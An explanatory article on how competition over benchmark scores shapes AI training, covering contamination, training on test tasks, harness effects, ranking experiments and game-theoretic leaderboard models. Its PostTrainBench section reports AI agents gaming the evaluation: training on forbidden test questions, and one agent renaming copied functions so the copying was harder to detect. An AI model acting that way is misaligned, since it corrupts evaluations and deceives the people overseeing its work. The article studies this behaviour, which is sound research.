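# Benchmark competition between AI labs and its effect on what models are trained to do

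## What a headline score is and how it can influence training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. MMLU, one of the best known, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on college-level subjects. AIME 2025 consists of problems from an American mathematics contest for school students. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug reports from real software projects, and a model solves one if its change to the code passes the project's tests.

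OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) publish tables of these percentages when they announce new models. A headline score is a result that a lab promotes in this way. A high ranking brings users, investment and press coverage, so labs have a reason to care about the score as well as the model.

### Who writes the tests and who reports the scores

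Universities, companies and non-profit groups write benchmarks. AI labs commonly run these benchmarks on their own models and report the results, though independent evaluators also run many of them.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 labs released in 2025. Of the people who wrote those benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. The industry share was 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025. Labs wrote 36 of the benchmarks, wholly or in part, and used them on their own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

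The tables had few benchmarks in common. About 63% of the benchmarks appeared in only one lab's announcements, and the most common, AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of the announcements. Labs also disagreed about what a test measured. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test, while others listed it under reasoning or agent skills.

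Labs also run many tests whose results they leave out of the table. Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open Tülu and Olmo models, estimates in his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that labs work to raise their scores on about 50 priority tests and then publish a subset. He gives no source for this figure. Baack and colleagues also treat the published results as a curated selection, but they counted only announcements and left out model cards, the longer technical documents that labs often publish alongside them, so a result missing from their data may still be public.

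### The case for benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on the subject, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase also used in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He explains it in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The classic method splits a dataset in two. Competitors use the training part however they like, and the organisers rank their models on the test part. According to statistical theory, access to the test part should be tightly restricted, because people who repeatedly check their work against the same test end up fitting it by accident. Researchers put it on the internet instead, and by Hardt's account the method should have failed.

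ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, guided improvements in image recognition for nearly a decade despite heavy competition. Researchers later compared its ranking of models with the ranking on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of tiny pictures, and found that the two largely agreed. Others built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, as unlike ImageNet as they could make it except in size, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another, so only the ranking was safe to rely on.

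A shared test can also reveal weaknesses. Quanta Magazine reports that the most advanced AI systems at the time could not beat simpler statistical methods on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the American defence research agency, and that funding suffered as a result. *Benchmarking Culture*, a summary of a conference talk by a researcher with nearly 25 years in machine learning, argues that the discipline "has no foundation beyond evaluation" and that its members have little besides demonstrations on shared data with which to persuade one another.

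### Why each lab now chooses its own preparation

ImageNet came with a training set. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) explain in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that everyone used to train on the same data and take the same test, so a higher score pointed to a better method. Language models, by contrast, learn from enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, and each lab picks its own mixture.

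Most benchmarks for these models supply little beyond the test questions. AIME has no official training set. MMLU has one, but *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that it leans towards reading comprehension, while the test asks about general knowledge. A model's score therefore reflects both its ability and how well its makers prepared it for that kind of question. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) note that released models differ in how prepared they are for any given test. Hardt compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a stronger one has not.

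Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training models for benchmark tasks to training athletes at altitude. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not forbid altitude training, and in time athletes everywhere took it up. The researchers expect labs to take up training on benchmark tasks in the same way. They propose that evaluators give every model the same training on a task before scoring it, a protocol known as tune-before-test or train-before-test.

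### How a lab trains and tests a model

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. Post-training then shapes behaviour, as UT Austin's *How models are made* puts it: how the model answers a question, when it refuses, and how it handles a task with several steps. Labs do much of the preparation for particular kinds of task in post-training, although they can also include it in pretraining.

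Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is one method of post-training. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with the right one or by running tests on the code. The training procedure uses the results as rewards, making attempts like the successful ones more likely. RLVR and automatically scored benchmarks both need tasks that a program can check, so a task that suits one will often suit the other.

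For longer jobs, labs use RLVR to train models in environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic grader. An environment might contain a folder of files, a command line, an instruction and a script that checks the outcome. Lambert mentions a public collection of more than 2,500 environments from the company Prime Intellect that also serve as tests. He expects training and evaluation to share more and more code.

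In a test of this kind, the model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and determines which tools it may use, what it keeps in memory and how often it may retry. The harness can change the score enormously. Lambert cites what he calls the extreme case, from a benchmark of small interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3. In one environment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one written by hand for that environment.

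### Five routes from a score to a model

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark called Mendbench has 300 bug reports from public software projects. The model receives each report with the project's code, and it succeeds if the repaired program passes a set of tests. A lab's new model fixes 120 bugs, a score of 40%, and a rival has just announced 48%. The lab can close the gap in five ways.

One is contamination, which means that the training data contains the test's own questions or answers. The 300 bugs came from public projects, so their repairs are also on the web, and the next collection of web pages for training picks some of them up without anyone intending it. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) describes a less obvious leak, in which an outside evaluator sends the questions to a company's model over the internet and the company later trains on what its users sent. Labs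 search their data for passages that match a test, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that this can miss paraphrased questions. The Mendbench score rises to 46%. The model has changed, but mostly by memorizing particular repairs.

The lab could instead train on the test task, meaning on material like the test's but without its actual questions. It gathers 20,000 other bug reports with their repairs and puts them in Mendbench's format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who named the practice, do not count it as cheating. Pretraining for the Qwen and Olmo 1.7 models, for example, included instructions with answers, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like questions and answers. This training also changes the model, which may have become better at repairing software or only more familiar with Mendbench's format. The score alone doesn't show which happened,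 though experiments can at least partly separate the two.

A lab can go further and build training environments that resemble the benchmark. It might set up 2,000 software projects, each with a bug and a set of tests, and reward the model when the tests pass. The model then practises the whole job, including opening files, running the program and trying again after a failure, instead of only seeing finished repairs. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a collection of 1,535 command-line training tasks. The team checked them for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning against 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. This is a sensible guard against contamination, but it cannot show how far a gain on Terminal-Bench would carry over to other work, because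 practising at the command line prepares a model for a command-line test even when no question overlaps.

Labs also choose among trained versions of a model by score. Lambert says that decisions about data mixtures, training settings and which version to ship all rest on benchmark numbers. Suppose the lab trains 20 versions of its model and keeps the one with the best Mendbench result. If some versions really are better at these bugs, the lab has found a better one, but part of the gain will be luck. Lambert's team ran the same tests three times on each of 14 models and found that scores on GPQA, a science test, varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If Mendbench had the same noise and all 20 versions were equally good, the top score would still be about 2.8 points above their true level on average, since the highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution lies about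 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A fresh run would remove that gain, but it would not correct for a version that happens to suit these 300 bugs and no others. *BAITBENCH* lists this as a separate kind of leak, because information about the test reaches the model through repeated scoring even if no question enters the training data.

Finally, the lab can change the harness or the results it reports without changing the model. It allows each attempt more time and three retries, and its Mendbench score rises from 40% to 51%. Its announcement then omits a mathematics test on which the rival is ahead. Harness changes can have effects this large in practice. According to Lambert, time limits three to five times longer added 6 to 15 points to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.

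This last route is the only one that changes just the score. Contamination, practice on similar tasks and practice in environments change the model itself, and selecting a model by its score changes which model customers receive. The harness can also benefit customers if the lab sells it with the model, and because labs train their models inside their own harnesses, the choice of harness can affect the next round of training.

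### Deliberate targeting and selection without intent

People in the field call it "benchmaxxing" when a lab raises a benchmark score through work that does little to improve the model's other abilities. The term suggests deliberate targeting, in which someone at the lab studies Mendbench and orders 2,000 environments to match it, and the score goes up.

Suppose a team that has never looked at a Mendbench question trains two small models on slightly different mixtures of data, keeps the mixture whose model scores higher across a set of tests that includes Mendbench, and repeats this forty times. Nobody aimed at Mendbench, but its scores still influenced the finished model because they counted towards every choice of mixture. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the pretraining mixtures for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 were chosen through extensive trials of this sort, which they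 count as implicit training on the test task. A lab makes a great many such choices, but each one carries only a little information about the test, so selection probably changes a model less than training on thousands of examples written to suit the test would.

The distinction affects what counts as evidence, because a lab may truthfully say that it trained on no Mendbench questions and had no plan to raise its score, even if the score influenced its training decisions. Private tests, whose questions are withheld from the labs, prevent contamination, but they still allow selection if a lab learns its score after every attempt. Outsiders can check very little of this because, as Lambert remarks, no lab discloses which public benchmarks it tried to improve on and which it kept aside for a final check.

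### Two questions

Lambert plainly thinks that scores steer labs' daily training decisions. It is harder to establish whether competition over headline scores leads labs to train for something they would otherwise have neglected, because training may also shape which benchmarks become popular. Lambert observes that popular benchmarks reflect the training practice of their time, moving from chat in 2022 and 2023 to hard mathematics and code, and now to whole pieces of professional work. A lab may train its model to repair software because customers pay for that, and test writers may simply follow. Baack and colleagues found that during 2025, announcements featured fewer tests of mathematics and coding and more tests of agent skills, such as planning and tool use, but influence in either direction could explain that shift.

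The ImageNet record gives some reason to hope that steered training produces ability beyond the test. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people are under pressure to raise it, gives reason for doubt. A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how the two can differ. Most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. At work, tasks depend on one another, other people have to be consulted, goals change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. The person in charge of a software project wants a repair that others can read and maintain, and sometimes wants to hear that the bug report is mistaken, but Mendbench gives no points for either. Longer tasks may narrow the gap, which is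 part of the appeal of measures such as the time horizon from the research group METR, but they are also harder to write well. According to Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, raising scores is expensive, but it is much clearer how to do that than how to create a meaningful benchmark at the frontier.

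## Experiments that train models for a test

Researchers can measure how much training for a kind of test raises a model's score by doing the training themselves. They take models that anyone can download, fine-tune them (train them further) on material like the test's, and compare the scores before and after.

### Older and newer models after the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Base models have gone through pretraining but not post-training. These had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers divided the models into those from before and after November 2023 because technical reports from about then on mention pretraining practices that may amount to training on the test task. Moving the date by a few months did not change the findings.

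Computing power also raises scores, so the comparison had to hold it constant. The researchers fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the compute used to pretrain it, and r is the score from guessing. Models start to beat guessing once log C passes c, and their scores then rise at rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. That advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

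The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. Newer models improved little, as one would expect if they had already been trained on similar material. Older models improved far more, and some that had scored at chance level made double-digit gains.

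A second experiment deliberately recreated the gap between older and newer models. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the larger older models for the tests and compared them with older models that had not been trained this way. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers then trained both groups further for the tests, the lead shrank to 0.6 points. Training for a test can therefore produce, by itself, a gap as large as the one between older and newer models. It is harder to establish whether it did so for any particular model, because most developers keep their training data secret.

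Equal practice also changed the comparison between model families. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked better than Meta's Llama 2, and Pythia, an open research family, did no better than guessing at any size. Afterwards, all three improved with compute at about the same rate and none stood out. The rise since November 2023 in the best accuracy at each level of compute was also only about a sixth as large after equal practice.

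Comparing models at equal compute misses the progress developers have made by training smaller models on more text. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored about as well as Llama 2 with 70 billion after a similar amount of pretraining compute, and it is much cheaper to run.

### Knowledge and answer format

MMLU gives the model a question with four possible answers, and the model picks one. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also have four answers per question, but the evaluator normally doesn't show them to the model as a list. The evaluator calculates which answer is the most likely continuation of the question according to the model, a method called cloze evaluation. Newer models had no significant advantage on either test in this form.

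When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in MMLU's style, the newer models now led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. When they scored MMLU by the cloze method, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. If the newer models had memorized the answers, they should have kept some of their lead in both formats. More likely, they had become better at choosing from a list without knowing much more.

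The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because it has no equivalent check. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics as well as how to lay out an answer. The newer models' 19-point lead may therefore include real skill that the older models acquired once they had the same training. Equal training removes the lead whether it came from mathematical skill or from knowing how to lay out an answer.

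The experiments also bear on emergence, the apparently sudden arrival of an ability as models grow. On MMLU, the older models scored at about chance level until pretraining compute reached about 1.3 × 10²² floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Above that, their scores rose sharply. After practice on 6,400 examples, the rise began at 5.6 × 10²¹ operations. After 64,000 examples, it began at 5.6 × 10²⁰, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% after it.

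Other researchers had attributed emergence to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model no credit for coming close. But when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which gives partial credit, the sharp rise on MMLU remained. Cloze evaluation made the rise smoother, so much of the sudden improvement on this test came from models learning to handle the multiple-choice format. Results on GSM8K were similar after practice. These findings do not rule out sudden gains in other abilities.

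### Model rankings before and after equal practice

If labs prepare their models differently for each test, benchmarks should disagree about which model is better, and training every model equally for each test should reduce that disagreement. Zhang and colleagues checked this with 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 trained models. They tried three learning rates for each and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions.

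They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The average across all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before practice and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs.

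Before practice, even benchmarks on the same subject often ranked models differently. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84 after practice. Natural Questions Open, a test of factual questions without multiple-choice answers, had been an outlier, but its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. These increases make it hard to attribute the earlier differences in ranking mainly to models having different talents.

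Fine-tuning might have created this agreement artificially, so the researchers compared the rankings with a measure taken before any fine-tuning. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and tested the models on texts from 2025, after the models' release. Among base models, the perplexity ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after practice (tau = 0.78), so the models already differed in ways that the later scores reflected. Among models that had been through post-training, tau was only 0.51. The researchers expected this lower figure because post-training tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

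Zhang and colleagues then looked for a single ability behind the scores. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying scales that reproduce most of the variation in a table of numbers. The first scale accounted for 70% of the variation before practice and 86% after it, and among Qwen models alone for 74% before and 93% after. A model's position on this scale also rose with its pretraining compute. The researchers conclude that one factor dominates model potential, their term for how well a model can do after preparation, and that much of the remaining variation before practice may reflect different exposure to the tests.

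The choice of models probably strengthens this result. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large models usually beat small ones at almost everything. Competing frontier models are likely to be closer in general ability, so smaller differences in particular skills could matter more to their ranking. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and only two required the model to write out an answer. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had gone wrong, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The experiment did not include long software tasks or tool use.

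The method is also limited in practice because many newer benchmarks lack training questions and some companies do not let outsiders easily fine-tune their models. For a person who wants to use a chatbot as it comes, the ordinary score is more useful because it measures how well the chatbot performs now. A company choosing a model to adapt to its own work learns more from scores after equal practice. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) argue in *Leaderboard Incentives* that equal practice would also weaken labs' motive to train for a particular test.

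### How far practice carries over

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for every benchmark and scored each copy on the benchmark it was trained for. They found that a model that does well after training for one test usually also does well after training for another. This is not evidence that training for one test improves results on another. A lab that trains heavily on mathematics could still end up with a model that is no better at medicine, or even slightly worse.

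The multiple-choice experiments offer some evidence that the benefit of training transfers between subjects when the format stays the same. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice questions also narrowed the gap between old and new models on the rewritten ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, to 1.4 and 0.9 points. But the newer models' advantage on MMLU nearly disappeared when the same questions were put in a different format. A lab that saw only the multiple-choice scores could easily mistake skill with the format for broader knowledge.

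Both teams fine-tuned models on questions with supplied answers, and neither compared this with RLVR, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. Their findings may therefore not hold for RLVR, which could teach a problem-solving method that is useful elsewhere or a habit that only satisfies the checker.

### AI agents that train other models

In the studies described so far, researchers chose the training material and gave it to the models equally. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) left that choice to AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code by itself. They asked each agent to train a small base model to score as high as possible on one benchmark. They paired four base models, of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

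An agent had ten hours, one high-end graphics processor and open access to the internet. It received no training data or starter code, but it could run the benchmark's scoring script while it worked. The instructions forbade training on the test's questions or answers, changing the script, and starting from a model that someone else had already post-trained. Afterwards a second AI system read the agent's code and looked for forbidden data or models. If it found any, the run received the untrained base model's score.

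Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall result. The table gives average percentage scores across the four base models. For the column with examples, the researchers put a few solved questions in the prompt and left out the usual chat formatting.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples | After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | Developers' own post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
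| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench, easier questions (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
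| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent tripled the base models' average, from 7.5% to 23.2%, but most of that rise does not require new ability. The base models scored 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would give 25%, because they often failed to answer in the required form. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised the overall average to 18.1%. The agent's lead of 5.1 points over that result came entirely from BFCL, where its advantage was worth about 5.5 points under the paper's weights. On the other six tests together, the models scored slightly lower after ten hours of training than they did with the examples. Rank and colleagues expect scores of around 30% to be fairly easy to reach by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers.

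An agent that trained a model for one test could outscore the model's own developer on that test. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to score 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. The agent trained only for BFCL, while Google had trained its version for conversation, code, several languages and much else. Rank and colleagues believe the agent's version is less capable in general. That is plausible, but the experiment tested each trained model only on its target benchmark, so it does not show how the training affected other abilities.

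### How often the agents trained on the test

The agents' notes showed that they understood the ban on test data. In an audit of the more recently added agents, the checking system still reported 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 of them in 84 runs, or about 14%. Eight of those 12 involved HumanEval, on which it had only 12 runs, so if each report concerned a separate run, two thirds of its HumanEval runs broke the rule. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive case, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

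MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times and wrote in a code comment that it was repeating the data "to overfit to GPQA". Claude Opus 4.6 copied test questions into files of supposedly synthetic examples. In one case it renamed the functions but kept their logic, descriptions and tests, which made the copying harder to detect.

Other cases of contamination could have been mistakes. The public copy of BFCL labels its test questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on them. A dataset that Claude Opus 4.6 downloaded contained problems derived from HumanEval, so an agent could contaminate its model without opening the test.

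One method is a borderline case between contamination and training on the test task. Claude Opus 4.6 examined the BFCL questions that its model had failed and wrote new training examples for the same kinds of failure. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, although their rules allowed agents to look at the questions. A lab could do the same with a public benchmark without copying any of its questions.

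Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be better at finding such shortcuts, since the highest-scoring agent also had the most violations. The evidence is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with an average of 21.6%, and had no violations. Several weaker agents also had fewer chances to be caught, with only one run per combination compared with three for Claude Opus 4.6. The checking system can also miss violations or report false ones.

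Cheating was probably more frequent in this experiment than it would be at a frontier lab, because the agents had only one score to raise, ten hours to do it, and no one who would use the finished model. A lab's customers will use its model for other things, and its employees may object to training on a test. These studies show how much practice can change a score and how an agent may behave when the score is its only goal. They don't show how much of this training any lab does, because none of them observed a frontier lab deciding what to put into its training data.

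Researchers have since begun trying to raise scores on PostTrainBench itself. *TrainExplorer* (2026) uses PostTrainBench's 28 combinations to compare newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with systems built specifically for automated post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several methods that have raised PostTrainBench scores by giving agents more structure, such as an organised search for training data or separate steps for planning and evaluation. RSI-Dojo generates many post-training tasks so that developers can record agents working on them and train a model on the recordings.

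## What game theory predicts when labs compete for rank

A lab deciding how much to train for a benchmark has to consider its rivals, because its rank depends on their scores as well as its own. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Chen and colleagues use it to ask whether labs competing on a leaderboard can reach a point where no lab wants to change how much it trains for the test.

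### The leaderboard game

The game has a benchmark designer and several labs, each with one model. Each model has an ability θ, which the labs know and the designer doesn't. The designer moves first and decides how much practice on the task, if any, to give every model before the test. The labs then choose, all at the same time, an amount e of extra training that serves this benchmark alone. A model's score is v(θ, e), where e counts all its practice on the task, whoever supplied it. A lab in rank r receives a reward R(r), such as users or publicity, and pays a cost c(e) for its own extra training:

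payoff = R(r) − c(e)

A higher rank is worth at least as much to a lab as a lower one. Each additional unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before, because labs use the cheapest training data first.

The results rest on three assumptions about scores:

- With equal practice, a more able model scores higher.
- Practice never lowers a score, but each further unit adds no more than the last, and the score levels off at a limit.
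- A weaker model needs more practice than a stronger one to reach the same score, and this difference does not shrink as the target score rises.

Chen and colleagues checked these assumptions by fine-tuning five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on nine benchmarks, using size as a proxy for ability. The results mostly fit the assumptions, with a few anomalies. Competing labs' models differ in more than size, so the check is only partial.

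### When the ranking can settle

A stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices from which no lab can gain by changing its own choice alone. Chen and colleagues show that a stable outcome must rank the models by ability. If a weaker model finished above a stronger one, the weaker model's lab must have trained more for the test, which it would only do if the higher rank was worth the cost. But the stronger model's lab could reach the same score with no more additional effort than the weaker model's lab would save by dropping back. It would also start from a lower level of effort, where each added unit costs no more. The higher rank would therefore be worth the cost to the stronger model's lab too, so that lab would train more and the outcome would not be stable.

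In a stable outcome, no lab trains for the test. The lab in last place gets the last-place reward however much it spends on such training, so it does best to spend nothing. The lab above it then stays ahead without it and also spends nothing. The same reasoning applies to each lab in turn, up to the top.

This outcome lasts only if no lab can profit by breaking it. Let e_req be the effort that the model in rank r needs to pass the model directly above it when nobody else has trained for the test. Its lab profits from overtaking if

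c(e_req) < R(r−1) − R(r)

If this holds for at least one pair of neighbours, the game has no stable outcome; otherwise, zero effort is stable. Jumping over two models at once doesn't change the condition, because under the assumptions it takes at least as much effort as the two single steps combined.

Suppose two labs' models would score 48% and 46% on Mendbench, the invented bug-fixing test, without special preparation. First place is worth $10 million more than second, and the trailing lab can take it by spending $2 million on training. It does, which gives the other lab a reason to respond. The bidding can continue until another step would cost one of them more than first place is worth. That lab gives up and cuts its spending to zero. The winner now has no reason to keep spending so much, but if it cuts back, overtaking it becomes cheap again. So whatever the two labs spend, at least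 one of them could do better by changing its own spending.

Large differences in reward between neighbouring ranks therefore cause the race. Chen and colleagues' theorem implies this, although they write at one point that "flat" rewards are the cause. The temptation is greatest for the lab in second place if only first place is rewarded, and for the lab in sixth if the top five places earn equal rewards. If rewards fall gradually from rank to rank, no lab has much reason to overtake another.

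It is uncertain how steeply real rewards rise with rank. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption, but customers may prefer better models, which also rank higher. Because customers have different needs, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) analyzes separate leaderboards for models with public weights or below a certain size or price. A lab that cannot lead overall can still gain from leading one of these.

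*Leaderboard Incentives* states in its abstract that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium. The paper's theorem supports this only where the reward for overtaking a rival exceeds the effort required, and Chen and colleagues did not measure what ranks are worth to labs. The theorem also covers only cases where each lab picks a definite level of effort, so it does not rule out an equilibrium in which labs choose their effort at random.

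### Why close scores feed the race

In this game, a lab gets the same reward for a rank whether its model leads by ten points or a tenth of a point, so overtaking a rival takes the least effort where scores are close together. Chen and colleagues expect this on older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, where the best models all score near the top. They also expect it on very hard or new tests where every model scores poorly, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

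The incentive to train for a test is clearer when the test is new and scores are low than when it is old and scores are near the maximum. On a new test, scores are close together and labs can still make easy gains from practice. Near the maximum, a lab needs fewer points to overtake a rival, but each point takes more effort, so the total effort could be higher or lower.

### How equal practice changes the incentive

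Tune-before-test, which makes rankings on different benchmarks agree more closely, could also change what labs do before the test. If the benchmark designer gives every model Δ units of practice, all the models, including the stronger ones, make the easiest gains before any lab's extra training counts. Chen and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the effort needed to overtake a stronger model never falls as Δ rises. With enough common practice, moving up the ranking always takes at least as much effort as the reward is worth, and it becomes stable for every lab to make no extra effort.

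Their example uses a formula in which a rescaled score rises with the logarithm of practice. If both models have the same lower and upper score limits, the effort that the weaker one needs is

e_req(Δ) = (1 + e_req(0)) × (1 + Δ)^(1/γ) − 1 − Δ

Here γ is the weaker model's learning rate divided by the stronger model's. For the pair of models that was hardest to stabilise, Chen and colleagues estimate e_req(0) at 13.7 and γ at 0.33. They suppose the higher rank is worth 1,000 units of effort. The values in the table follow from their formula.

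| Common practice (Δ) | Extra effort needed to overtake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 |
| 1 | about 120 |
| 2 | about 410 |
| 3 | about 980 |
| 4 | about 1,920 |

Without common practice, the weaker model's lab uses about 14 units of training to overtake its rival, for a gain worth 1,000 units. After three units of common practice, the gain from overtaking is only slightly larger than the training required. After four, the training required is almost twice the gain. If a unit is one training step on eight examples, as in the experiment behind these estimates, the evaluator needs only 32 examples per model to provide those four units.

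The four-unit figure depends heavily on γ. At 0.33, the stronger model learns about three times as fast as the weaker one, so common practice widens the gap between them. If both learned equally fast, the formula would reduce to 13.7 × (1 + Δ), and deterring overtaking would take 72 units of common practice. If the higher rank were worth a million units, the requirement would be about 39 units at the estimated ratio and about 73,000 with equal learning rates. Rival frontier models probably learn at more similar speeds than a small and a large model from the same family, so four units is likely too few for them.

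Chen and colleagues also estimated the effect on Winogrande, a test of working out which noun a pronoun refers to. Without common practice, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the order of at least one pair of Qwen2.5 models. After 3,000 steps of common practice, the estimate was 384,668 steps. They trained the models for only 3,000 steps, so the larger figure extends the fitted curves to more than 120 times the longest training they observed. It supports the claim that overtaking becomes much harder, but the exact number is unreliable. On HellaSwag, further training could not let a smaller model catch up with a larger one, so the smaller model's developer would have had no reason to try.

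The game treats the evaluator's practice and the lab's own training as interchangeable. This is reasonable for familiarity with an answer format, which a few examples can teach. But if a lab has trained its model with RLVR in 2,000 software environments, a short round of fine-tuning may not give rival models the same benefit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires extra computing power from evaluators and can make it harder to distinguish what a model can do from how well it adapts during evaluation.

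### Effort moves to what the test measures

The leaderboard game has only one kind of effort, so it can't show what a lab neglects while it trains for a test. Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and good writing so they could drill the basic skills in the test.

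In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer may be able to measure only some of them. If the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best bonus for task 1 depends on

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ measures how work on one task changes the cost of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ measures how steeply the cost of task 2 rises. The bonus equals this expression divided by a term for the worker's dislike of risk and the noise in the measurement.

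When the two tasks compete for the same time, C₁₂ is positive and a bonus for task 1 draws effort away from task 2, so the best bonus is smaller and may be zero. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a building contractor whose work is worthless without care that the owner can't measure. If the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus, a fixed fee is best, because any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the effort to speed.

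A lab divides staff, computing power and training time among the skills it wants in a model. If a high rank on Mendbench becomes more valuable, the lab has a reason to move resources from readable code, which earns no points there, to passing tests. But if practice at repairing bugs also teaches the model to write clearer code, pursuing a higher score can improve both skills.

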